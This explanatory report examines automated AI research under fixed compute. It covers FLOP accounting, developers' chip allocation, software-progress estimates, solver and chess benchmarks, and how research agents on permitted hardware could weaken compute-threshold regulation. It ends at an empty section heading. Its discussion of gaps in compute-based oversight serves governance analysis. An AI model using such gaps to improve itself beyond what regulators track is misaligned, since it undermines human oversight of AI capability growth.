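# Automated AI research under a fixed compute budget

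## What does it mean for AI to improve without more compute?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI systems by proposing changes to how models learn, writing the code, running experiments and judging the results. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of that work. Its automation has become an issue for governments because most proposals for regulating advanced AI track or limit the hardware that developers use, but developers also improve their models by changing the software. If AI systems take over the search for better software, models could become much more capable on chips that a law or treaty already permits.

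### Compute, FLOP and H100-equivalents

"Compute" means both the hardware that trains and runs AI models and the amount of work that hardware does. The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training gradually adjusts using data to improve the model's output. The model's training compute is the total number of operations used in training.

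FLOP measures the amount of computation done, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs for a week at its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the total for the training run.

In practice, chips run well below their top speed because they spend time waiting for data. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that developers get 15% to 35% of top speed during the main phase of training. Nvidia H100s have a top speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 30% of that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 94 million chip-hours, or 39,000 H100s for 100 days. This costs nearly $190 million at a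 rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

A large developer's fleet mixes chips of several makes and generations, so analysts convert everything into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Measured by top speed, an A100 counts as about a third of an H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The ranges are wide (OpenAI's runs from 1.25 million to 2.2 million), but even at the low end, the 39,000-chip run would have occupied only about 3% of OpenAI's fleet.

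Converting compute to H100-equivalents loses information. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, points out that FLOP per second leaves out a chip's memory and its links to other chips, both of which matter a good deal for running a finished model. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore support quite different numbers of agents.

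### How a developer divides its chips

Developers use their chips to train the models they release, to run experiments to find out what to put into those models, and to run finished models for customers and their own staff, which is called inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). Anthropic leaned further toward research that year, spending about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, according to another Epoch AI breakdown.

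The training runs that produce named models take a surprisingly small share of R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu put it at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. Using stock market filings, they found shares of 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of money, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully planned final run does, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the actual computation.

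An AI system that does research uses compute for inference when it runs and for experiments when it launches tests. A rule that applies only to the final training run covers neither use.

### Software progress

Software progress is improvement in AI from anything other than more or better chips. It comes in several kinds.

A model's architecture is how its parameters connect and the order in which it processes its input. The best-known architectural advance is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which nearly all large language models use. It turned compute and data into capable models far more efficiently than earlier designs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) notes that the transformer's inventors used about as much data and compute as researchers already had available.

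Changes to the training method can alter, for example, the size of each parameter update or the rule that sets its direction. Better data also helps, such as cleaner text, harder problems, or examples generated by another model.

Post-training is what developers do to a model after the main training run, called pre-training. OpenAI made ChatGPT this way, by modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold an informative conversation. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, usually took around 1% of the compute of the main run, while post-training improvements could be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute.

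Finally, developers can improve the tools around the model, often called scaffolding. Without changing the model's parameters, a program can give it a web browser or have one copy check another's work, and the combination solves problems that the model alone cannot.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sorts improvements made without more compute into two types. An efficiency improvement lets a new system use less compute to do what an older one did. A capability improvement lets a new system do something that an older one did badly or could not do. In practice the two types overlap, because a developer that can train the same model with half the FLOP will often use the saved compute to train a bigger model.

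Analysts combine hardware and software in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

Software efficiency here is the compute needed to reach a given model quality in a base year, divided by the compute needed now. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, and by 2028 its researchers can reach the same quality with a quarter of the FLOP. Relative to 2026, software efficiency is then 4. If the developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP again in 2028, its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵, and the new model should be about as good as one trained with the 2026 methods and four times the FLOP. Similarly, a fourfold gain in inference efficiency lets the same chips run four times as many copies of a model.

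The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Forethought roughly estimates that software progress doubles effective compute every six months, or quadruples it every year. Together they multiply effective compute by about 13 a year. With no new chips, the fourfold software gain would remain if software progress did not slow down once the supply of chips for experiments stopped growing. That is a large assumption, and researchers disagree about it.

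The formula also oversimplifies, because the multiplier depends on the task and the scale of training. A new technique may be worth a factor of five on mathematics problems and not help at all with translation. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites work by Gundlach and colleagues in which several of the most important innovations helped by different amounts at small and large training sizes. Some improvements, such as ChatGPT's conversational manner, are also hard to express as a multiple of compute.

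### Research agents and the research cycle

A research agent is an AI system that carries out AI research tasks. It consists of an ordinary trained model and a program that runs the model in a loop. The model writes a command, the computer executes it and returns the result to the model, and the model writes the next command. With access to a code repository and some chips, a research agent can do much of what a junior researcher does at a keyboard.

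One turn of the research cycle might begin, in a made-up but ordinary case, with training text that contains many near-copies of the same web pages.

1. Somebody has an idea: if the developer removes the copies, the model should learn more per FLOP. People used to get such ideas from papers, from odd results in earlier runs and from one another.
2. Somebody writes the code, which here means a filter for the text, a training script and a test to measure the outcome. Engineers used to write and debug all of it.
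3. The chips run a small experiment, training two small models on the same number of FLOP, one with the filter and one without. People used to start the runs, watch for failures and interpret the results.
4. If the filter helped, the chips repeat the comparison at larger sizes. This step exists because many ideas that do well in small experiments do badly at scale, as people in the industry told interviewers whom Scher cites. Epoch AI notes that developers often call the experimental runs that prepare for a final training run "derisking runs". Senior researchers used to decide which ideas deserved the chips.
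5. The developer adopts the change, by building the filter into its next big training run. People used to make this decision as well.

So people once did everything except the arithmetic. In principle, nothing in the list requires a person. Scher describes the leading companies as working to automate their own engineers and researchers, with humans still important as of mid-2026. The fifth step also doesn't have to wait for a big training run. A better fine-tuning method, or a better tool around the model, can go into use within days on an existing model, which may be the one doing the research.

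### Why regulators chose compute

Data, algorithms and trained models are information, so anyone who has a copy can share it and still keep it. This makes them very hard to control. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make them a useful target for policy: large computing sites are detectable because they hold thousands of specialized chips and draw a lot of power; owners can exclude people from using the chips; the chips' computing power is easy to quantify; and a handful of firms dominate the key steps of making them.

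Large projects are conspicuous because they cost so much. Compute was Anthropic's biggest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion, according to the company's stock market prospectus (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Most of that capacity comes from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the following quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Analysts can also say roughly where the world's chips are. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

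Heim and Koessler also note that a developer can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts, whereas the finished model can only be tested after training. A cloud provider can confirm the figure without learning anything about the model's design. They add that a developer cannot get around a limit by using less compute, because with a given method less compute produces a weaker model.

Governments have used training compute to decide which models to regulate. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Other proposals would go further and cap the size of training runs or the number of chips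 an actor may hold.

Heim and Koessler link compute to risk only indirectly, through a chain of loose correlations from compute to the model's error on its training task, from error to abilities, and from abilities to risk. They recommend the threshold only as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look. They also expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk, which they classed as "natural progress rather than active circumvention attempts." They thought this would happen gradually, leaving regulators time to adjust the threshold. They wrote that effective compute would track risk better than raw FLOP but is much harder to measure.

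### Where research agents cause trouble

The claim that a developer cannot get around a compute limit is true only if its algorithms stay the same. A developer at its limit can use its permitted chips to run research agents that improve the algorithms. If the agents do this well, the distinction between natural progress and circumvention is no longer very useful, and the expectation of gradual change is also in doubt, because it was based on the pace of human research.

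Suppose a company with a million H100-equivalents moves a third of them from serving customers to running research agents, without buying, shipping or building anything. Regulators who count chips would see no change. To detect the shift, they would have to know what the chips were computing. Scher lists monitoring the content of inference among 28 candidate methods for verifying research limits, though some of the 28 are not ready for use.

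The company may not need a large declared training run either. According to research that Scher cites, about half of the innovations behind two well-known language models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. That is more computing power than most people own, but far too little to detect reliably. The method that Heim and Koessler recommend counts only the main training run, so it leaves out post-training gains, although a recital of the EU's AI Act suggests including them.

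Improving AI without more compute would not need many people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of human researchers matter for advancing the most capable models, few enough that an authority could conceivably keep track of them. Copying an AI agent takes moments. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that there could soon be nearly 2 billion AI agents of all kinds, as an upper bound. That figure assumes cheap models, most of which would make poor researchers, but even a very small fraction of them would outnumber the human researchers.

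Scher concludes that a durable halt to AI progress would have to restrict research as well as chips. Forethought, which does not propose a halt, wants governments to monitor companies' research and test the strongest models those companies use internally. Only the larger test, the fourth step above, still leaves a physical trace, because an idea that fails at scale is worth little and testing it at scale takes many chips. It is not publicly known how much this need for chips limits research.

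## How much have algorithms improved on fixed hardware in chess, SAT solving and other computing?

Programmers were getting better performance from the same chips long before anyone trained a language model. Some 1990s programs for chess, logic and industrial planning still run, so researchers can run old programs on modern machines and modern programs on old machines to see how much of the progress came from software.

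### Separating the two gains

Running an old and a new program on both an old and a new computer separates software progress from hardware progress. Comparing a 2000 program on a 2000 computer with a 2020 program on a 2020 computer measures only the total. Running the 2020 program on the 2000 computer shows what better software would have achieved without new chips, which is the case that matters for a compute cap, while running the 2000 program on the 2020 computer shows the effect of the chips alone.

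In the simplest case, hardware and software gains multiply. If the new machine runs either program 20 times faster, and the new program is 50 times faster on either machine, the two together are 1,000 times faster. This may not hold for real programs, because people write software for the computers they have. A new program may need memory that an old machine lacks, and an old program may use only one of a new machine's eight cores. An old program also often fails to finish on a problem that a new one solves in seconds, so there is no ratio to compute.

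### Chess

Elo ratings measure the strength of chess engines from their results against rated opponents. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 purpose-built chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whose rating was then about 2850.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Sebastian Hippke estimated how little hardware a modern chess engine would have needed to play at Kasparov's level. He had Stockfish 8, a leading open-source engine, play 10,000 games against older engines and against copies of itself that could examine fewer positions per game. Stockfish played at Kasparov's level when limited to about the speed of a 486, a desktop chip from 1994. Hippke put the gain from software at a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. He called the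 gap a hardware overhang, meaning that the chips were good enough before the algorithms were.

He repeated the measurement in 2021, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using Stockfish speeds that people had recorded on real old PCs. That moved the date from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary PCs running the engines of their own day reached the same level only around 2006, so better software would have reached it about nine years earlier, on slower chips.

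The 2021 data also show that the value of hardware depends heavily on the starting point. Cutting Stockfish 8 from 17.5 million positions per move to 273,000, a 64-fold reduction, lowered its rating by 272 points. The next 64-fold reduction lowered it by 1,127. In Hippke's earlier experiment, the gap between old and new engines narrowed on the slowest machines, where no algorithm can do much.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same eight years, a good desktop processor became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three. Measured in rating points, he credited software with 50% to 70% of the gain. The range is wide because the Stockfish team's own tests put the two versions 631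 points apart, while an independent rating list put them 379 apart. He ran only games of 30 seconds or less.

He also played a much older engine, Rebel 6, against a current Stockfish on equal hardware. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match gives almost no information about how much better it is.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that the best chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and that noisy estimates were consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the gain. Progress was smooth until one engine, Rybka 3, produced nearly all of the gain between 2006 and 2013 in a single jump. The Swedish list of chess computer ratings switched to faster machines at the same time, so a reader using only that list could have attributed the whole jump to hardware.

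### SAT solving

A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by AND, OR and NOT, and decides whether some choice of values makes the formula true. Chip designers use these solvers to look for errors in circuits. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible choices of values, so a solver has to rule out huge numbers of them at a time.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared new solvers on old hardware with old solvers on new hardware. The software team consisted of three solvers from 2016 to 2019 running on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III. The hardware team consisted of three solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 computer. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 formulas, which came from a standard test set that was neither too hard for the old solvers nor too easy for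 the new ones. They also ran the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one. The table gives the number of formulas solved, and the pooled rows count a formula if at least one of the three solvers solved it.

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Old solvers, pooled | 87 | 124 |
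| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| New solvers, pooled | 124 | 198 |

The software team (new solvers on old hardware) and the hardware team (old solvers on new hardware) each solved 124 formulas when their solvers' results were pooled. Individual solvers did better on the software team, averaging 94 formulas against 80. Twenty years of software progress helped about as much as twenty years of hardware progress. The gains also reinforced each other. From a baseline of 87 formulas, either one alone added 37, and both together added 111.

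MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, solved the most formulas on the new machine but did worst of the three new solvers on the old machine. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware. They also warned that the results might not hold for other test sets or solvers.

All six solvers use clause learning, an idea from the 1990s. When a solver hits a dead end, it works out which earlier choices caused the conflict and adds a rule that keeps it from making the same combination again. The new solvers' lead therefore comes from later improvements, such as simplifying the formula before and during the search, restarting more often and deleting learned rules that do not help. To compare solvers with and without clause learning, Fichte and colleagues also ran textbook solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote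 in a uniform style, without hardware tricks. His basic backtracking solver, which has no clause learning, solved 6 formulas on the 1999 computer and 4 on the 2019 one, while his clause-learning solver solved 31 on the older computer and 98 on the newer one. When a separate program simplified the formulas first, the basic solver did benefit from the newer computer, going from 4 formulas to 45.

Measured gains depend heavily on the choice of test problems. Grace found gains of 5% to 15% a year in SAT competitions, and much faster gains in retrospective surveys, which used problems chosen after the fact. In one survey, a formula that took a 1994 solver 311 seconds took a 1996 solver 0.02 seconds. It is unclear which computers the survey used, but two years of hardware progress cannot explain a factor of 15,000. The same survey includes a formula that no solver from 1994 to 2008 could finish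 within the time limit.

### Linear and integer programming

Linear programming finds the cheapest or most profitable plan when the costs and limits are simple sums, as when a refinery decides how much of each crude oil to buy. In integer programming, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of ships to send. That makes the problem much harder, and a solver typically has to solve many linear programs to solve one integer program.

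Companies have sold software for linear and mixed-integer programming since the 1960s, and researchers can measure progress directly by running the old versions. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, tested successive releases of CPLEX, a commercial solver. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared the best solvers of about 2001 with the best of 2020. They measured the hardware gain separately, by running the same code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor.

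| Study | Problem | Period | Speed-up from hardware | Speed-up from software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby | Linear | 1988–2004 | 1,600 | 3,300 |
| Bixby | Integer | 1991–2007 | (same machines throughout) | 29,000 |
| Koch and colleagues | Linear | 2001–2020 | 20 | 9 |
| Koch and colleagues | Integer | 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 |

Bixby's figure for linear programming works out to about 66% a year, and Koch and colleagues' figure to about 12%. Bixby reported in 2012 that the standard linear programming algorithms had hardly improved since 2004. But in the mid-1980s, after nearly 40 years of work on the simplex algorithm, the usual method, people also expected no further significant gains from it. Most of the 3,300-fold speed-up came after that.

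For about thirty years, commercial integer programming solvers left out ideas that researchers had published, and the solvers got faster mainly because machines and linear programming did. In 1998 the developers of CPLEX systematically added as many of these ideas as they could, and that single release was more than ten times faster than the one before.

The 29,000-fold speed-up deserves some caution. Bixby compared each version of CPLEX with the next on 1,892 real-world models and multiplied the speed-ups together. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Lodi that compared the first and last of the same versions directly, on 1,734 models, and found an average speed-up of only 68. Lodi's number is surely too low, because the 1991 version solved just 15% of the models within the time limit, and the study counted the limit as the running time for the rest, which could have taken far longer. Bixby's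 method can give too high a number, because it multiplies averages taken over somewhat different sets of models. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) adds that the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells solvers, designed a similar benchmark for linear programming and had an incentive to show large progress.

Koch and colleagues tried to avoid this by averaging only over problems that both generations of solvers could solve, so their factor of 50 leaves out the largest gains. Of the 240 integer problems in a 2017 benchmark, 149 could not be solved by any old solver, even with a whole day on a modern computer, while the new solvers typically needed under two minutes. To show how easily one could inflate the result, Koch and colleagues also computed a single score that included the failures. The apparent speed-up ranged from 37 to 8,125, depending on the time limit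 and the penalty for missing it.

Raising the time limit for the old solvers from two hours to a day let them solve only 14 more problems. The researchers concluded that making new problems solvable takes better algorithms. They also saw diminishing returns from algorithmic improvements, with each new idea helping a smaller share of problems.

### Most algorithms do not improve like this

People write histories of chess engines and commercial solvers partly because those programs improved so much. Grace looked at six areas (SAT, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning) and found that software had generally contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware. She warned, however, that reports of progress often come from people with a reason to advertise it. One of her examples comes from a report making the case for large-scale scientific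 simulation, which says that between 1970 and 1995 algorithms sped up simulations of certain magnetic materials ten-million-fold, while chips sped them up a thousandfold. In factoring, the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year while the computing power used rose ten-thousand-fold over two decades, and she could not tell how much of the record's growth came from hardware.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used a much broader sample. From 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, they identified 113 "families", each containing all the exact algorithms for one problem, such as sorting a list. They compared algorithms by the number of steps each needs in theory, without running them. If an old algorithm needs about n² steps on an input of size n and a new one needs about n log n, the gain at each size is the ratio of the two.

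About half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because a method whose step count grew exponentially was replaced by one whose step count grew far more slowly. Between these extremes, the rate of improvement depended on the size of the input. With a thousand items, 18% of families had improved faster than computer hardware, compared with 30% with a million items and 43% with a billion. The median family improved by 6%, 15% and 28% a year at those three sizes.

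Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms improve in large, infrequent steps, whereas chips improved fairly smoothly. Some families of algorithms stopped improving because they had reached a mathematical limit. For example, no method that sorts by comparing pairs of items can beat roughly n log n steps. A gain on paper can also be useless in practice. The 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd method for multiplying matrices has so much overhead that, as far as Sherry and Thompson knew, nobody had ever implemented it. Such inflated overhead was rare, however, in the roughly two-thirds of families where they could check.

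### An algorithm that AI found in 2026

In autumn 2026 an AI system made progress on two problems after decades of little improvement. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. People had sped up both, but never by enough to lower the exponent, and many computer scientists assumed that nobody could. They proved that a faster algorithm for any of a long list of other problems would yield a faster one for 3SUM or shortest paths. Under that assumption, they took these proofs as a sign that the other problems were hard too.

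*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the running-time exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended it, and Claude verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

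The algorithm solves a counting problem to which both of the others reduce. The input is a network with two large groups of points and one small group, along with a list of pairs, each with one point from each large group. The task is to count, for each pair, the points in the small group that connect to both. Multiplying two matrices that record the connections gives the count for every possible pair, but most of those pairs are not on the list. The new method uses Coppersmith's 1982 matrix multiplication algorithm but performs only the operations that the listed pairs need. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried something similar with other matrix algorithms, including one based on Coppersmith–Winograd, and failed.

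In practice the saving is negligible. The new method for 3SUM needs fewer steps than the old one by a factor of n to the power 0.0008, which is less than 2% for a billion numbers. To halve the work, n would have to be about 10³⁷⁶, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. These figures ignore the overhead of fast matrix multiplication, which would probably make the new method slower than the textbook one on any real input.

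The assumption was that no algorithm could get below an exponent of 2 by any fixed amount, so even a drop to 1.9992 refutes it. The proofs that tied other problems to 3SUM and shortest paths now give faster algorithms for many of those problems, including one that biologists solve to compare RNA structures. Earlier proofs that 3SUM takes on the order of n² steps covered only algorithms that work in a restricted way, and the new algorithm does not work that way.

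### What carries over to AI models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) surveys other fields and reports that algorithmic progress has often been worth a doubling of compute every one to two years, though some fields have stagnated. Forethought estimates a faster rate for AI, a doubling every six months. The older fields therefore make it plausible that AI can improve a great deal on fixed chips, but they are a poor guide to the rate.

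Progress in other areas of computing shows how unevenly algorithms can improve. Integer programming software had improved modestly for decades before CPLEX made a tenfold jump in 1998. Most of the ideas behind the jump were already in print, but there was no reason to expect it from the earlier record. Heim and Koessler expected regulators to have time to adjust compute thresholds as algorithms improved. That is reasonable if AI software improves steadily, but risky if it improves in jumps, as CPLEX did.

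Sorting has a proven lower limit on compute, but nobody has proved a useful one for training a model with a given ability. Limits that experts believe in but haven't proved can turn out to be wrong, as happened with 3SUM. Progress can also slow down without any such limit, as it did in linear programming.

The biggest difference from a cap on chips is that all these experiments run new software on old machines, but people discovered that software on newer ones. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, according to Hippke, and Bixby recalls that the computers of the 1970s let people try ideas that had been unworkable on earlier ones. Under a cap, researchers would have to make their discoveries on the capped hardware too, which could slow them down. But they would also spend years fitting their software to that hardware, which nobody did for the Pentium III.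 Hippke guesses that adapting Stockfish 8 to old machines might make it a few times faster. None of these experiments measures the size of either effect.

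## How fast does software improve AI models, and how much compute do the discoveries take?

Hippke measured progress in chess by fixing a playing strength and finding how little hardware newer software needed to reach it. Analysts of language models do the same with training compute. They find an older and a newer model that perform equally well, compare the FLOP used to train each, and convert the difference into a yearly rate.

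Clean pairs like that are rare. Companies often keep their compute figures secret, and tests become too easy within a few years. A new model also usually combines better methods with more compute, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

### The historical estimate

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analyzed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They used each model's loss on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so lower is better. Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the size of the model and the amount of training text:

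L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. Ho and colleagues assumed that each year of software progress has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the product of the two factors is the yearly gain in effective compute.

Their best fit had effective compute doubling every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to 3. They credited the transformer with a 7.2-fold gain (3.3 to 45.7), worth nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

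Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 gives a total software gain of 22,000-fold, while the physical compute used to train the largest models grew roughly a million-fold. But Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They warned against concluding that modern methods would let a tiny model match a huge one.

### Newer estimates

Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collects the estimates made since then. Most use a simpler method, which is to pick a capability level, plot the compute of each model that reaches it, and measure how fast the compute required falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), on which Ho also worked, included a check of this kind alongside a statistical model. Scher made an estimate in 2025, as did Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

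Two other groups ran experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained old and new kinds of model side by side and extrapolated the differences to larger sizes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Coverage |
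|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 1.5–64× (with updated data) | Pre-training |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 2–40× | Mostly pre-training |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2–50× | Mostly pre-training |
| Scher | 16× | 2–200× (around his overall guess of 20×) | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× | All training, including post-training |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Not given | Pre-training, 2012–2023, extrapolated |
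| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | Pre-training, runs up to 10¹⁹ FLOP |

Ho's guess has therefore moved from 3× to about 10×, while the controlled experiments give 1.6× to 2.1×. Forethought's fourfold rate falls between them. The choice of rate matters a great deal for a compute cap, since three years of improvement yields a factor of 8 at 2× a year and 1,000 at 10×.

The high estimates rest on few data points, and extrapolating from so few can give implausible rates. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the training compute. If that gain repeated every month, software would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Ho also accepts Whitfill's criticism that the original paper wrongly assumed all developers had equally good software at any given date, an error that could bias the estimated rate substantially up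 or down. Developers can also tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, which inflates measured progress, although Epoch AI's review treats this as a modest correction.

Individual comparisons support a severalfold gain per year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on a broad knowledge test, which Ho converts to a 2- to 5-fold gain per year. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure.

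### Better data and distillation

The method Ho and colleagues use to measure "algorithmic progress" cannot separate better algorithms from better training text. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better text accounts for most of the progress. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter heavily and write synthetic examples for the tasks they care about.

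Patel and Han found that, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved models as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Making both changes was equivalent to about 15 times the compute (1.57 times a year for six years), far less than the product of 44. Measuring innovations one at a time and multiplying the gains will therefore overestimate progress. They add that small models may benefit unusually much from careful filtering, because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. They also think that many model changes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that tests on small runs miss.

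Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also complicates the estimates. DistilBERT kept 97% of its larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so the result looks like a thirtyfold software gain. On fixed hardware, distillation lets a developer get existing abilities with less compute, but it does not by itself take the developer beyond the best model it can already train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the fall in the compute needed to run models, and that training and inference estimates measure different things even though both give a halving time of six to eight months.

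### Gains that grow with scale

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty, because the gain from an innovation may not be a single number.

They first took a small transformer and removed modern components one at a time. Most components gave a gain of less than 2 times. All the changes they tested, including the move from the LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time) to the transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9 times, although the individual gains multiplied to 21.7. Adding generous estimates from other papers for better data, better tokenizers and one further design change brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

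In experiments that trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, the avoidable part of the loss fell roughly as a power of compute, C^(−k), for both designs, but k was larger for the transformer. Suppose k is 0.075 for an old design and 0.1 for a new one (made-up but plausible values). To match an old model trained with compute C, the new design needs compute proportional to C^(0.075/0.1), so its advantage grows as C^0.25. With 10,000 times more compute, the advantage is ten times larger.

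The transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. When this trend is extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, the move from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text contributes a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes contribute a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Most of the measured progress would then come from two ideas whose gains grew with the compute budget. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same decade might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have given.

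The choice of baseline can also determine whether a study finds any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers whose compute rises every year while their design stays the same. All of them use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the model. The series improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because its efficiency is always twice theirs.

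The extrapolation is the weak point. The largest models in the scaling experiments had under 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the relevant sizes. The result is also sensitive to small errors in k, and people have spent far less effort tuning LSTMs at scale than tuning transformers. Still, the finding fits well with Patel and Han, who started in 2019, after the transformer was introduced, and found only a modest gain from recipes.

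### The NanoGPT speedrun

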